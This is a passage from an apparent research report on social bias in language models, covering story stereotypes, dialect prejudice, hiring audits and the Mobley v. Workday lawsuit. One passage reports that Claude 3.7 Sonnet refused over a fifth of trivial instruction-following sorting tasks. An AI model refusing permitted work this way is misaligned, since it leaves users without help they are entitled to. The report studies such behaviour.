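They found 1,580 different associations, and 247 people in Britain rated how harmful each one was on a five-point scale. Those with a median rating of 4 or more counted as harmful. Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Google's Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations, alongside about 200 harmless ones, such as children being students. When the prompt specified a job in business, finance or law, 12 of the 23 models made the character Jewish disproportionately often, and nine gave the character such a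 job disproportionately often when the prompt specified a Jewish character. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 99.7% on BBQ, showed both patterns.

The counts look worse than they are because the raters defined harm broadly. For example, all 23 models made characters in poor health disabled more often, which the raters counted as harmful even though it is hardly a prejudice. All 23 also linked low income with little education, which the raters counted as harmful too. The prompt also asked the models to reveal details of the character's background, so these stories contain far more social information than ordinary bedtime stories do.

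The number of harmful associations was unrelated to a model's size, but it was slightly higher for models that ranked better on a public leaderboard (a correlation of 0.48 among 21 models). That may only be because models that write better put more detail into 200 words.

In a smaller test, stories written with no instruction about bias contained 94 harmful associations. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" left the number at 94, while forbidding stereotypes lowered it to 81. That drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop in associations of all kinds was.

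### How much the models have in common

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that models largely share their harmful associations, probably because they share training data, but the figures support this only in part. Only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models (the main text and the appendix give different figures). Of the 50 that the raters considered most harmful, four appeared in all 23 models and 14 in just one.

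Differences between companies were modest. OpenAI's models produced between 22 and 33 harmful associations and Google's between 35 and 45, but Anthropic's ranged from 21 to 38, so two models from one company can differ more than two from different companies. The models shared a core of associations, with many individual additions, as one would expect of models that learned from much the same web but went through different post-training.

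### A story is not a belief

No single story in the collection is evidence of prejudice. A novelist can invent a Jewish banker without believing anything about Jews in general, and a model whose character needs a job has to choose one.

The pattern across hundreds of stories is evidence of which details the model supplies when the prompt doesn't call for them. The model is expressing a stereotype rather than relying on it, because the stories contain no real person for it to misjudge. Such stories can still influence people, as the pictures of white male managers did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment. But no number of stories can show whether the model would also treat a real customer differently.

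### Different languages, different stereotypes

When the researchers analysed each language separately, roughly half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. The English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. The link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages tied to developing countries. A few associations, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

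For each language, Le Jeune and colleagues also listed the unremarkable majority groups where people speak it and the minorities that need protection there. Prompts in a language generally produced fewer harmful associations about its majority groups and more about its minorities. The exception was Christians, who drew more harmful associations in the languages of mainly Christian countries. The researchers think a model may associate "Christian" in an English prompt with poor Latin American migrants, and so apply a stereotype about migrants to Christians.

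A company that checks its chatbot only in English could therefore miss about half of the problem or more. Durmus and colleagues got a different result with survey questions, where translation did not reliably move a model's opinions towards those of the language's speakers. The two findings are compatible, because a story needs a setting and the language suggests one, while a survey question about taxes needs no setting.

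In *From Language to Country to Valence*, an audit from November 2026, Sun (2026) tested six models on 12,000 Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German, rather than on translated sentences. Three annotators had unanimously labelled each post as a stereotype about gender, race or religion. Each model chose ten times between two versions of every post, such as one with a male engineer and one with a female engineer. The models filled in the person and the job together because, in gendered languages, the grammar would have revealed the answer if only the job were missing.

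The score for a post is

B = 2 × |X − 5| / 10

where X is the number of times out of ten that the model chose the stereotype. Eight stereotyped choices give 0.6, but so do eight choices against the stereotype. The score measures how one-sided the choices are and not which side they favour, as Sun says plainly.

The average was lowest for English (0.250) and highest for German (0.319), with Spanish close behind. Spanish scored highest for gender, while German scored highest for race and religion, so a single figure per language hides differences between topics. Scores also varied within English, with posts from Australian forums scoring higher than posts from Canadian ones (0.279 against 0.220). But the posts differed in subject and wording as well as in language and country, so none of these gaps can be attributed to language or country alone.

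The scores themselves are also hard to interpret. A model that chose each answer at random would score 0.246 on average, because ten random choices rarely split five and five. The three commercial models mostly scored below that. A model could score that low by favouring whichever answer came first. Sun swapped the order of the answers, so a model that always picked the first would choose each version about half the time and look balanced. The six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were also at least two years old by then. The audit gives a good reason to test with local text, but it doesn't show that any model favours stereotypes.

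### Who decides what is harmful

Companies increasingly use models to rate other models' answers, so it matters whether models recognise a harmful stereotype. Le Jeune and colleagues had the 23 models rate the 1,580 associations too. The models' average ratings correlated moderately with the human ratings (0.62).

Compared with the British raters, the models underestimated the harm of stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income, and overestimated it for gender. The gaps were small, between 0.1 and 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but their direction was consistent across companies' models. Education and income were also among the characteristics with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a model that checks its own output would be most lenient about some of the stereotypes it produces most often.

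The human raters in this comparison were a narrow group. Nine in ten were white, and all lived in Britain, so a stereotype about an Indian caste or region might mean nothing to them. The researchers chose a uniform panel to avoid averaging opposing views. They say their figures are probably too low for other languages.

### Dialect without any mention of race

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of reliance. It adapts an old technique from linguistics, in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English that had the same meaning. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". They placed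 each text in a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts didn't mention race. Because people who speak differently often write about different things, the researchers also ran the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects, and the results were similar.

The adjectives came from a series of studies that began in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe various ethnic groups. White Americans' answers about Black people have become more favourable over the decades. The models associated the dialect with words more negative than any answers in those studies, including the ones from 1933. When asked about African Americans by name, however, most of the models gave answers more positive than any in the human studies. GPT-4 associated only favourable words with African Americans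 and only unfavourable ones with people who wrote in their dialect.

The models also made decisions. They convicted 68.7% of the defendants who spoke African American English and 62.1% of the others, on no evidence except the defendant's own words. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of the dialect and 22.8% of the others. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

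These tests closely fit the definition of reliance, at least where the two texts had the same meaning, because only the dialect changed and the judgement changed with it. To check whether the models were biased against non-standard writing in general, the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text containing errors, and neither explained the result. The tests don't show how large the effect would be in practice, since no court decides a case on one tweet and a real file would contain other evidence besides the defendant's dialect.

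Human feedback did not seem to reduce the models' prejudice against speakers of African American English. From GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human ratings, the average favourability of the words the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For speakers of the dialect, it rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be chance. The two models differ in other ways, but the result makes sense because hardly any raters will compare how a model treats two dialects. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the study can't show how large the gap is in the models of late 2026.

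### Julia and Ben

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar gap between what models say and what they associate, using a simpler test. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, they gave models a list of two kinds of words, such as career and family words, and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, next to each. The score is the proportion of stereotyped choices for one kind of word plus the proportion for the other, minus 1. If a model writes "Ben" next to six of seven career words and "Julia" next to five of seven family words, it scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. A model that always writes "Ben" scores 0. Models that looked unbiased on standard tests showed stereotypes on 15 of the 21 topics.

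The historian's model would probably score high too. Someone who has to put a name next to "wedding", with no other information, will find it easiest to follow the familiar pattern, whether or not they believe in it. There is the same dispute about the human test that inspired this one. In *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, Hauser and Schwarz connect people's scores on such tests to which words occur together in everyday language. People can associate two words because they have heard them together, even if they don't hold the attitude that the association suggests.

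Bai and colleagues therefore also asked the models to make decisions about people. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), they report that the word scores predicted these decisions better than similarities between word vectors did. However, they put both tasks into one prompt for this comparison. A model that has just written "Julia" next to "wedding" may then make a decision consistent with that pairing, so the word scores could be less predictive of decisions made in a separate prompt.

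GPT-4 was also less likely to be biased when it judged one person at a time than when it compared two. This is another reason to distrust BBQ, where a model can always avoid the comparison by answering "unknown".

Newer models still show the associations, though some show them less if they reason first. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test on the 15 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 with reasoning off and 0.18 with it on. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 scored 0.41 and the reasoning model o3 scored 0.13. Reasoning made almost no difference for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI one because both scores come from the same model.

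Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word that mostly appears near bad things, and "restore" mostly appears near good ones. Reasoning did not weaken these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to reduce the influence of word statistics in general. More likely, it gives models an opportunity to detect a stereotype and apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training. The association remains, but the model's written reasoning overrides it in the answer. This correction may fail where the stereotype is hard to detect, as with dialect, or where a company turns reasoning off to save money.

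*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a retest on medical topics, found an average score of 0.38. More capable models scored higher, with DeepSeek-Chat at 0.47 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B at 0.22. A model that small may know fewer stereotypes, or it may follow the instructions less consistently, which would also bring its score closer to zero.

### What a longer chain of reasoning means

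The human test measures how long people take to respond. Reasoning models allow a comparable measure because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025, published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026), Lee and Lai counted the tokens in those steps. In one condition, for example, they told a model always to put men under "career" and women under "family", then asked it to sort the name Steve. In the other, they reversed the rule. Both tasks are trivial because the instruction contains the answer.

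OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was statistically significant in nine of the ten tests, which covered race, gender, age and other subjects. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models mostly showed the same pattern.

One objection is that an unusual pairing takes more work because it is unusual, whether or not anyone is prejudiced. Lee and Lai's results support this. All the models also used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a task that doesn't involve social prejudice. The extra tokens show that an instruction conflicts with an association the model has learned, and the historian's model would use them too. For social groups, that association may come from prejudiced text, but the number of tokens can't show where it came from, and the models usually followed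 the instruction in the end.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the measure even harder to interpret. It behaved like the other models on flowers, weapons and age, but on race and gender it used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It also refused more than a fifth of requests, and 84% of those refusals came when the rule matched the stereotype. o3-mini refused less often, but 85% of its refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, which is a strange result for safety training. The question of whether the task was about bias appeared in 88% of Claude's reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

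Lee and Lai found that worry about the stereotype doesn't quite explain Claude's extra tokens. Claude wrote less when the rule went against the stereotype, yet it mentioned the psychological test by name far more often in that condition (1,231 times versus 441). They leave the cause open. A long chain of reasoning can come from an unfamiliar pairing or from reluctance to repeat a familiar one, and these explanations imply nearly opposite things about a model.

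The reasoning steps a model writes may not produce its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research in which models did almost as well after half of the steps were removed. It is therefore safer to test whether a model relies on a stereotype by looking at its answers.

### Associations that are true of the world

Some of what these tests count as bias is accurate. The British raters in StereoTales were also asked whether each association was common in reality. Of the 50 they considered most harmful, they thought 26 were common, including the one between low income and little education. They rejected the one between Jews and finance. These are opinions, not statistics, but they show that people can consider an association both true and harmful. Lift doesn't show whether an association is accurate either, because it compares a model's characters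 with each other and not with a census, so a lift of 2.5 could exaggerate reality, match it or understate it.

Accuracy is a good defence of a model knowing that illiteracy is more common in the villages of some countries, since a model that didn't know this would give worse advice to a charity there. It is a weaker defence of relying on that knowledge when writing fiction, because a model that follows a true average can still write thousands of stories in which no villager ever reads a book.

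Whether a model should rely on a stereotype depends on what other information it has about the person and on the question it is answering. If a villager has written the model a long letter, her village's literacy rate adds nothing to the evidence that she can read, and a model that still explains things to her as if she couldn't is making a mistake. If the model has only her location, the rate could improve its guess. Dialect may be weak evidence of what job someone has, because American schools and employers have treated Black people badly for a long time. But a court has to decide whether a particular defendant committed a particular crime, and the imprisonment rate among people who talk like him is no evidence of that.

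## From absorbed prejudice to discrimination

A model's judgement of somebody does little damage until a person or a program acts on it, for example by rejecting a job application. Laws against discrimination apply to such acts whatever tools an employer uses, so a company can't escape them by saying that software has no prejudices of its own.

### Legal terms and types of harm

*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. For example, an employer might discard every application from a woman. In EU law, a claimant doesn't have to prove hostility, and a defendant usually can't justify the treatment with a generalisation, even an accurate one. For example, young men cause more expensive car accidents than young women, but in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice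 struck down the exception that had let insurers charge the sexes different premiums. The American counterpart is *disparate treatment*, for which courts generally require proof of intent.

*Indirect discrimination* means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, without sufficient justification. A warehouse that hires only people over 180 cm tall excludes nearly all women, which is illegal unless the work requires that height. Americans call this *disparate impact*. *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (Hartz, Henthorne et al., 2025) defines it as liability for a policy's disproportionate effect on a group, even without evidence of intent. For decades, American regulators used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to find suspicious cases. If an employer interviews 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women,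 the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. That is below four fifths, so the procedure deserves scrutiny.

It isn't obvious whether a biased model discriminates directly or indirectly. Nobody told Amazon's résumé program to mark down women, which suggests indirect discrimination. But the program reacted to the word "women's", which few men's résumés contain, and that suggests direct discrimination. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that European and British lawyers too readily treat biased software as indirect discrimination. The classification matters because an employer can defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. That defence is hardly ever available for direct discrimination, except on grounds of age.

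Researchers in machine learning also distinguish between allocative and representational harm, terms Kate Crawford popularised in a 2017 lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*. An *allocative harm* is the loss of a resource or an opportunity, such as a loan or a job. A *representational harm* is a demeaning or distorted portrayal. Google's advice about being alone with an Algerian did representational harm, because it demeaned Algerians as a group but didn't take anything away from a particular Algerian. Discrimination law deals mostly with allocative harm, so a model can write thousands of stories about Jewish bankers without giving anyone grounds to sue.

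### The argument in five steps

Many people believe that absorbed prejudice is a central risk for discrimination. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training data contain a society's prejudices.
2. Models absorb these prejudices.
3. Models shape decisions about people.
4. Those decisions put protected groups at a disadvantage.
5. Scale, uniformity and opacity make this worse than the scattered bias of human decision-makers.

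The evidence in earlier sections supports the first two steps well. The other three need separate tests, because a model may absorb a prejudice but never apply it to anyone, or may produce prejudiced scores that nobody looks at.

### How much models decide

Employers use software to handle job applications. One of the largest suppliers is Workday, an American company defending a lawsuit described below. People submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting system in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony that the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*.

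But an application can pass through such a system without any model scoring it. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two court filings in which Workday says that customers have to switch on the disputed AI features. The plaintiffs had described applications to some 600 employers, of which only 112 had enabled any of these features. Workday has an interest in making the share look small, and the 600 aren't a random sample, but the figure is a good reason not to count every customer of an AI company as an employer that lets AI choose.

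In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants took on the bias of a simulated AI system. When the system favoured one race, they chose that race's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some could still be influenced even though they thought the system's recommendations were poor or unimportant. This is evidence against what companies usually say when a model scores applicants, which is that a person makes the decision and will catch errors. Taking an implicit association test beforehand helped a little, raising the choice of candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype by up to 13%. The participants were not professional recruiters with a reputation to protect, so the effect could be weaker in real hiring.

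A recruiter also has less chance to correct a ranking than a participant who sees every candidate. According to the figures for Workday, there are about 13 applications for each offer. If the recruiter opens only the top twenty, the applicant in ninetieth place is in effect rejected by the ranking alone, without any human judgment, good or bad.

### What hiring audits find

Economists use correspondence experiments to measure discrimination by human employers. They send out invented applications that are alike except for a detail such as the name, then count the replies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies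 accounted for nearly half of this gap.

Researchers can run the same experiment on a model in an afternoon, and many have. The results point in different directions.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested models that turn texts into vectors and rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. Each test covered one model and one occupation, so the percentages measure how often the researchers detected a preference, not how many applicants lost a job because of it.

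Chatbots asked to act as hiring managers have favoured women in hiring but not in pay. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models also rated them as better qualified. Yet most of the models advised paying the women less. Gerszberg and her colleagues call this a double standard, though the pay gap was small, at less than three cents on the dollar overall and 11 cents in the worst case, one model's advice on consulting jobs. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but it is still good evidence that a model can favour a group on one question and disfavour it on another.

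A preference for women is also sex discrimination under American and European law, so an audit that finds one doesn't clear the model. But it is evidence against the idea that models simply copy the prejudices of their corpus, because hardly anyone would expect a corpus so full of male engineers to produce such a preference. Gerszberg and her colleagues suspect that the models overcompensate when they detect a risk of bias, which would make the preference a product of post-training.

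The problem persists when résumés carry no names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with 100 anonymous résumés written for real job advertisements in Singapore. It added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups, without changing the qualifications. A Malay applicant's résumé, for instance, might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque. The models identified ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and sex nearly as well, mainly from the activities and hobbies.

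In one part of the study, each model compared a résumé containing such details with the same résumé without them. Chinese men ranked best, averaging 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian applicants ranked last, at about 6.6. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked lowest. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged about six or seven percentage points. Asking the models to explain their choices didn't reliably reduce the gap, which grew slightly on average.

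Some of the added details could matter to an employer. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and a Singapore firm may value Mandarin even when its advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues point out that the order of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They stress that they measured how sensitive models are to strong cues, not how often real applicants are harmed.

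Taken together, the audits support the claim that model decisions often change with characteristics that should be irrelevant, in a direction that depends on the system and the cue. They don't support the broader claim that models generally disadvantage the groups a society has treated worst. Current chatbots seem to do best when the signal is obvious, such as a woman's first name. The results from Singapore and the dialect experiments of Hofmann and colleagues suggest they do worse when the signal is indirect, as one would expect if raters and developers mainly corrected what they could see.

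### Rejected by everyone

Audits of single models can't test whether matters get worse when many decision-makers use the same model. Suppose that five employers each reject half of the same applicants. If they decide independently, 0.5⁵ of the applicants, or about 3%, are rejected by all five. If they all use the same program in the same way, 50% are. The total number of acceptances doesn't change, but they all go to the same half of the applicants. The other half suffer *systemic exclusion*, which is rejection by every decision-maker to whom a person applies.

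*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for this in ten language models from ten providers, including Google, IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba. It tested the base and post-trained versions of each model, 20 versions in all.

Each test gave a model a job vacancy and two applicants in the same occupation and asked which applicant to interview. The researchers built the vacancies and profiles from large collections of real job advertisements and online career profiles, covering 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. They then changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a white or Black man or woman who was either under 35 or over 45, which made eight variants of each applicant. The model judged each variant 20 times, with the order of the two applicants reversed in half of the trials. Each version of the model made 121,600 decisions in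 total.

Race made little difference after post-training. In most of the models the effect was one percentage point or less, and the two clear exceptions favoured Black applicants. Women did slightly better than men in most models, and almost ten points better in Nvidia's.

Age was different. Base models called back older applicants about 2 points less often than younger ones, and post-training widened the gap by 3.6 points. The gap grew in eight of the ten models, and in IBM's it went from nothing to 10 points. The developers of one model, Olmo, had published copies from several stages of post-training. Nearly all of the change in Olmo's gap came in the first stage, when it learned from example answers, and later training on preferences and checkable tasks hardly affected the gap. This is only one model, so the same may not hold for the others.

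It isn't clear why example answers should have this effect. The profiles listed only a job title, a degree, a school, a graduation year and some skills. A model that has learned to look for promising candidates might rate a 1995 graduate lower than a 2015 graduate with the same title. Whatever the reason, older applicants would be at a disadvantage.

Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half of the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. By this standard, ten employers who each tossed a coin would exclude about 1% of applicants, and ten who always made the same choice as each other would exclude about half. Across the eight groups, the rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for the post-trained ones. After post-training, the rates differed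 mainly by age, averaging 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

Most of the overall increase is unrelated to prejudice. Post-trained models agreed more because their choices depended more on how well an applicant's title, degree and skills matched the vacancy. This match explained 16.5% of the variation in their choices, up from 9.3%. Several of the base models barely responded to the profiles, and choosing by coin toss would produce an even lower rate of exclusion than theirs, so their low rate is not evidence of fairness.

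Whether inequality between the groups grew depends on how one measures it. Bone and colleagues compare the highest and lowest rates by the gap between them, which widened from 5.4 to 9.5 points. But the ratio between those rates fell from 2.9 to 1.8. Similarly, if each of the five employers rejects 55% of one group and 50% of another, independent decisions exclude 5.0% and 3.1% from all five, while identical decisions exclude 55% and 50%. Identical decisions exclude many more people from both groups and widen the gap in points, but they bring the ratio closer to one. For an older applicant the difference in points probably matters more, because it is the extra risk of getting no interview anywhere.

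The test also differs from a real job search. All ten models compared the applicant with the same rival for the same vacancy, whereas someone who applies to ten companies faces different rivals at each one. In a second version, the models rated single applicants from 1 to 10, and the post-trained models' exclusion rates rose to between 47% and 55%. The exclusion rate therefore depends on the set-up, but the disadvantage for older people appeared in both versions.

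An average age gap of under six points would also pass the four-fifths rule. If half of all applicants get an interview, such a gap means that roughly 53% of younger applicants and 47% of older ones get one, a ratio of 0.89. An employer that checked only its own figures would see little reason for concern, even if nearly every other employer's system also favored younger applicants.

### Whether machines are worse than people

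Human employers discriminate too, and catching them is harder. Kline and his colleagues needed tens of thousands of fake applications to measure a gap of two percentage points. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that software could make discrimination easier to detect, since an investigator can change one detail, run the program again and compare the results. Nobody can do that with a manager, who may not know her own reasons.

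This is a strong objection to the claim that machines are more opaque than people, but it assumes that the investigator has access. A rejected applicant can't run the employer's program and often doesn't know whether there was one. An employer that bought the program may not know much about it either. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's statement that the data it handed over in the lawsuit contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, although age discrimination is one of the main claims. Software makes a good audit possible, but someone still has to order the audit and keep the necessary records.

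The comparison also depends on how human bias is spread across companies. Kline's study suggests that a Black applicant who avoids the worst fifth of large companies avoids nearly half of the harm. If companies share a program, there may be nowhere better to apply, but they don't all buy the same program or use it in the same way. Workday says that two companies built its three disputed features on different data, and that each customer configures them. If so, the features are less uniform than the shared Workday name suggests.

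Using the same decision program widely may be objectionable even if the program is unbiased. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer's arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone, because employers are generally free to choose for silly reasons. But a program that repeats the same arbitrary choice across much of the economy can lock a person out of many opportunities, and nobody can justify that to him. On this view, an applicant whom every system marks down for an unusual résumé layout has a complaint, even if he belongs to no protected group.

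### Whether stereotypes are the main cause

Even if models discriminate, stereotypes from the corpus may not be the reason. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found that bias scores for word vectors don't predict unequal errors in the systems that use them. If absorbed associations caused most of the harm, we would expect models with stronger associations to do more of it.

The finding shows that association tests are a poor guide to harm. It doesn't show that associations have no effect, because a system may use only some of what its vectors contain, and later training can strengthen or override the rest. The dialect experiments are better evidence of whether associations matter, since they tested the models' decisions directly. Regulators should therefore test decisions, because a clean score on an association test is weak evidence that a system is harmless.

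Unequal treatment also has well-documented causes other than absorbed prejudice. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined passed over sick Black patients because it predicted costs instead of needs. Missing data can do similar harm. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The most likely explanation is that developers had trained and tested them on too few faces of darker-skinned women, which can cause errors without any stereotype about these women. The models that sorted invented villages into different jobs also could not have absorbed a prejudice about those villages, because none existed.

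Nobody has measured how much of the discrimination by machines each cause accounts for. When researchers have been able to trace a large allocative harm to its source, they have usually found a badly chosen label or a gap in the data. This may be partly because such faults are easier to trace, since a label is a single column in a table, while an association is spread over billions of parameters. Still, the evidence better supports calling absorbed prejudice one important cause of discrimination than calling it the central one.

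The causes also overlap. Black patients cost less partly because of how doctors and insurers had treated them, and photographers and engineers had reasons for collecting some faces and not others. Prejudice can therefore affect a model by shaping the conditions that the training data records, even if the data contains no prejudiced sentences.

### Accurate data and past injustice

Hellman, a legal philosopher at the University of Virginia, argues that this should trouble us even when the data are correct. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018), she discusses American insurers that refused to cover women whose partners had beaten them, or charged these women more. The insurers were right that the women were more likely to need medical care or to die. But they were at greater risk because somebody had wronged them, and by using that risk against them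 the insurers carried the wrong into another part of their lives. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice* and holds that decision-makers have a reason to avoid it.

She applied the idea to machine learning in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. Past injustice can make data inaccurate, as when police record more crime in a neighbourhood only because they patrol it more. It can also make accurate data unfavourable to people, as when they do worse at a job because their schools were bad. Better measurement solves only the first problem. The argument therefore goes beyond the usual complaint about bias in AI, because even an accurate model can compound an injustice.

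Hellman thinks other reasons can outweigh the duty not to compound injustice, so a hospital may refuse to hire a surgeon who lacks the skill, however unfair her schooling was. Critics can object that the duty is too broad, because injustice has affected nearly every fact an employer might consider. An employer would have to know the history behind each fact, which is practically impossible when a model combines thousands of them.

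Benjamin Eidelson's *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021) distinguishes two complaints about accurate predictions. One is that they can wrong a particular person by building on an injustice she has already suffered. The other is that they can keep a whole group visibly at the bottom, which harms society whether or not each member has suffered an injustice. The second complaint is easier to act on, since an employer can count how many members of each group it hires without investigating anyone's past. It is also close to the idea behind disparate impact.

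### *Mobley v. Workday*

A closely watched American case on these questions began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and was rejected every time. In July 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She cited the number of rejections, their timing (some arrived outside business hours and within an hour of an application), and Mobley's allegation that the system had learned from biased training data.

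The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it seems. If every application had the average chance of an offer, about 7.6%, roughly one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But someone with a quarter of that chance would have about a 15% probability of such a run, and could simply be applying for unsuitable jobs. The quick replies at night are better evidence that a program made the decision, though they don't show why it rejected the applicant.

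In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim, because Mobley had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. More than 15,000 have joined. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin rejected it in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that she refused in July to let the company appeal immediately.

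The plaintiffs explain the bias in essentially the same way as this report. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so it learns to prefer people who resemble them. Columbus' BIN 1230 adds that Workday disputes this, and that Mobley's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could reveal his race. Another plaintiff says that employment gaps and medical leave can reveal an illness. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that Lin allowed that allegation in June 2026, along with claims under California law.

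Workday replies that its tools aren't trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. Even if this is true, the tools could still discriminate. The models in the Singapore study had no field for ethnicity either, but they could infer it from a list of languages.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of everyone affected by the alleged race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the group of older applicants as well. Bot Mutiny quotes Workday describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs report the same silence and rejections from employers that had the disputed features switched off. If the outcomes really are the same, the features can't explain them,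 but a few people's recollections are much weaker evidence than a comparison of rejection rates across millions of applications.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Much depends on whether the company treated the plaintiffs in a common way, because they can sue as a group only if it did. If every employer's system worked differently, the plaintiffs would probably have to sue one by one, and the argument that a single program excludes people everywhere would be weaker. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

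### The law in the United States and the European Union

Mobley's surviving federal claims rest on disparate impact, a legal theory the US government now opposes. Earlier in the case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, had supported him. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. That September, the EEOC told its investigators to close all pending charges based on it, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025).

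Other agencies followed. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the National Law Review lists the departments of the Interior and Transportation among those that did the same in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* reports that the consumer finance regulator ended disparate impact claims under the main fair lending law, so a claim against a lender now requires evidence of intentional bias. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to drop its rules on discriminatory effects.

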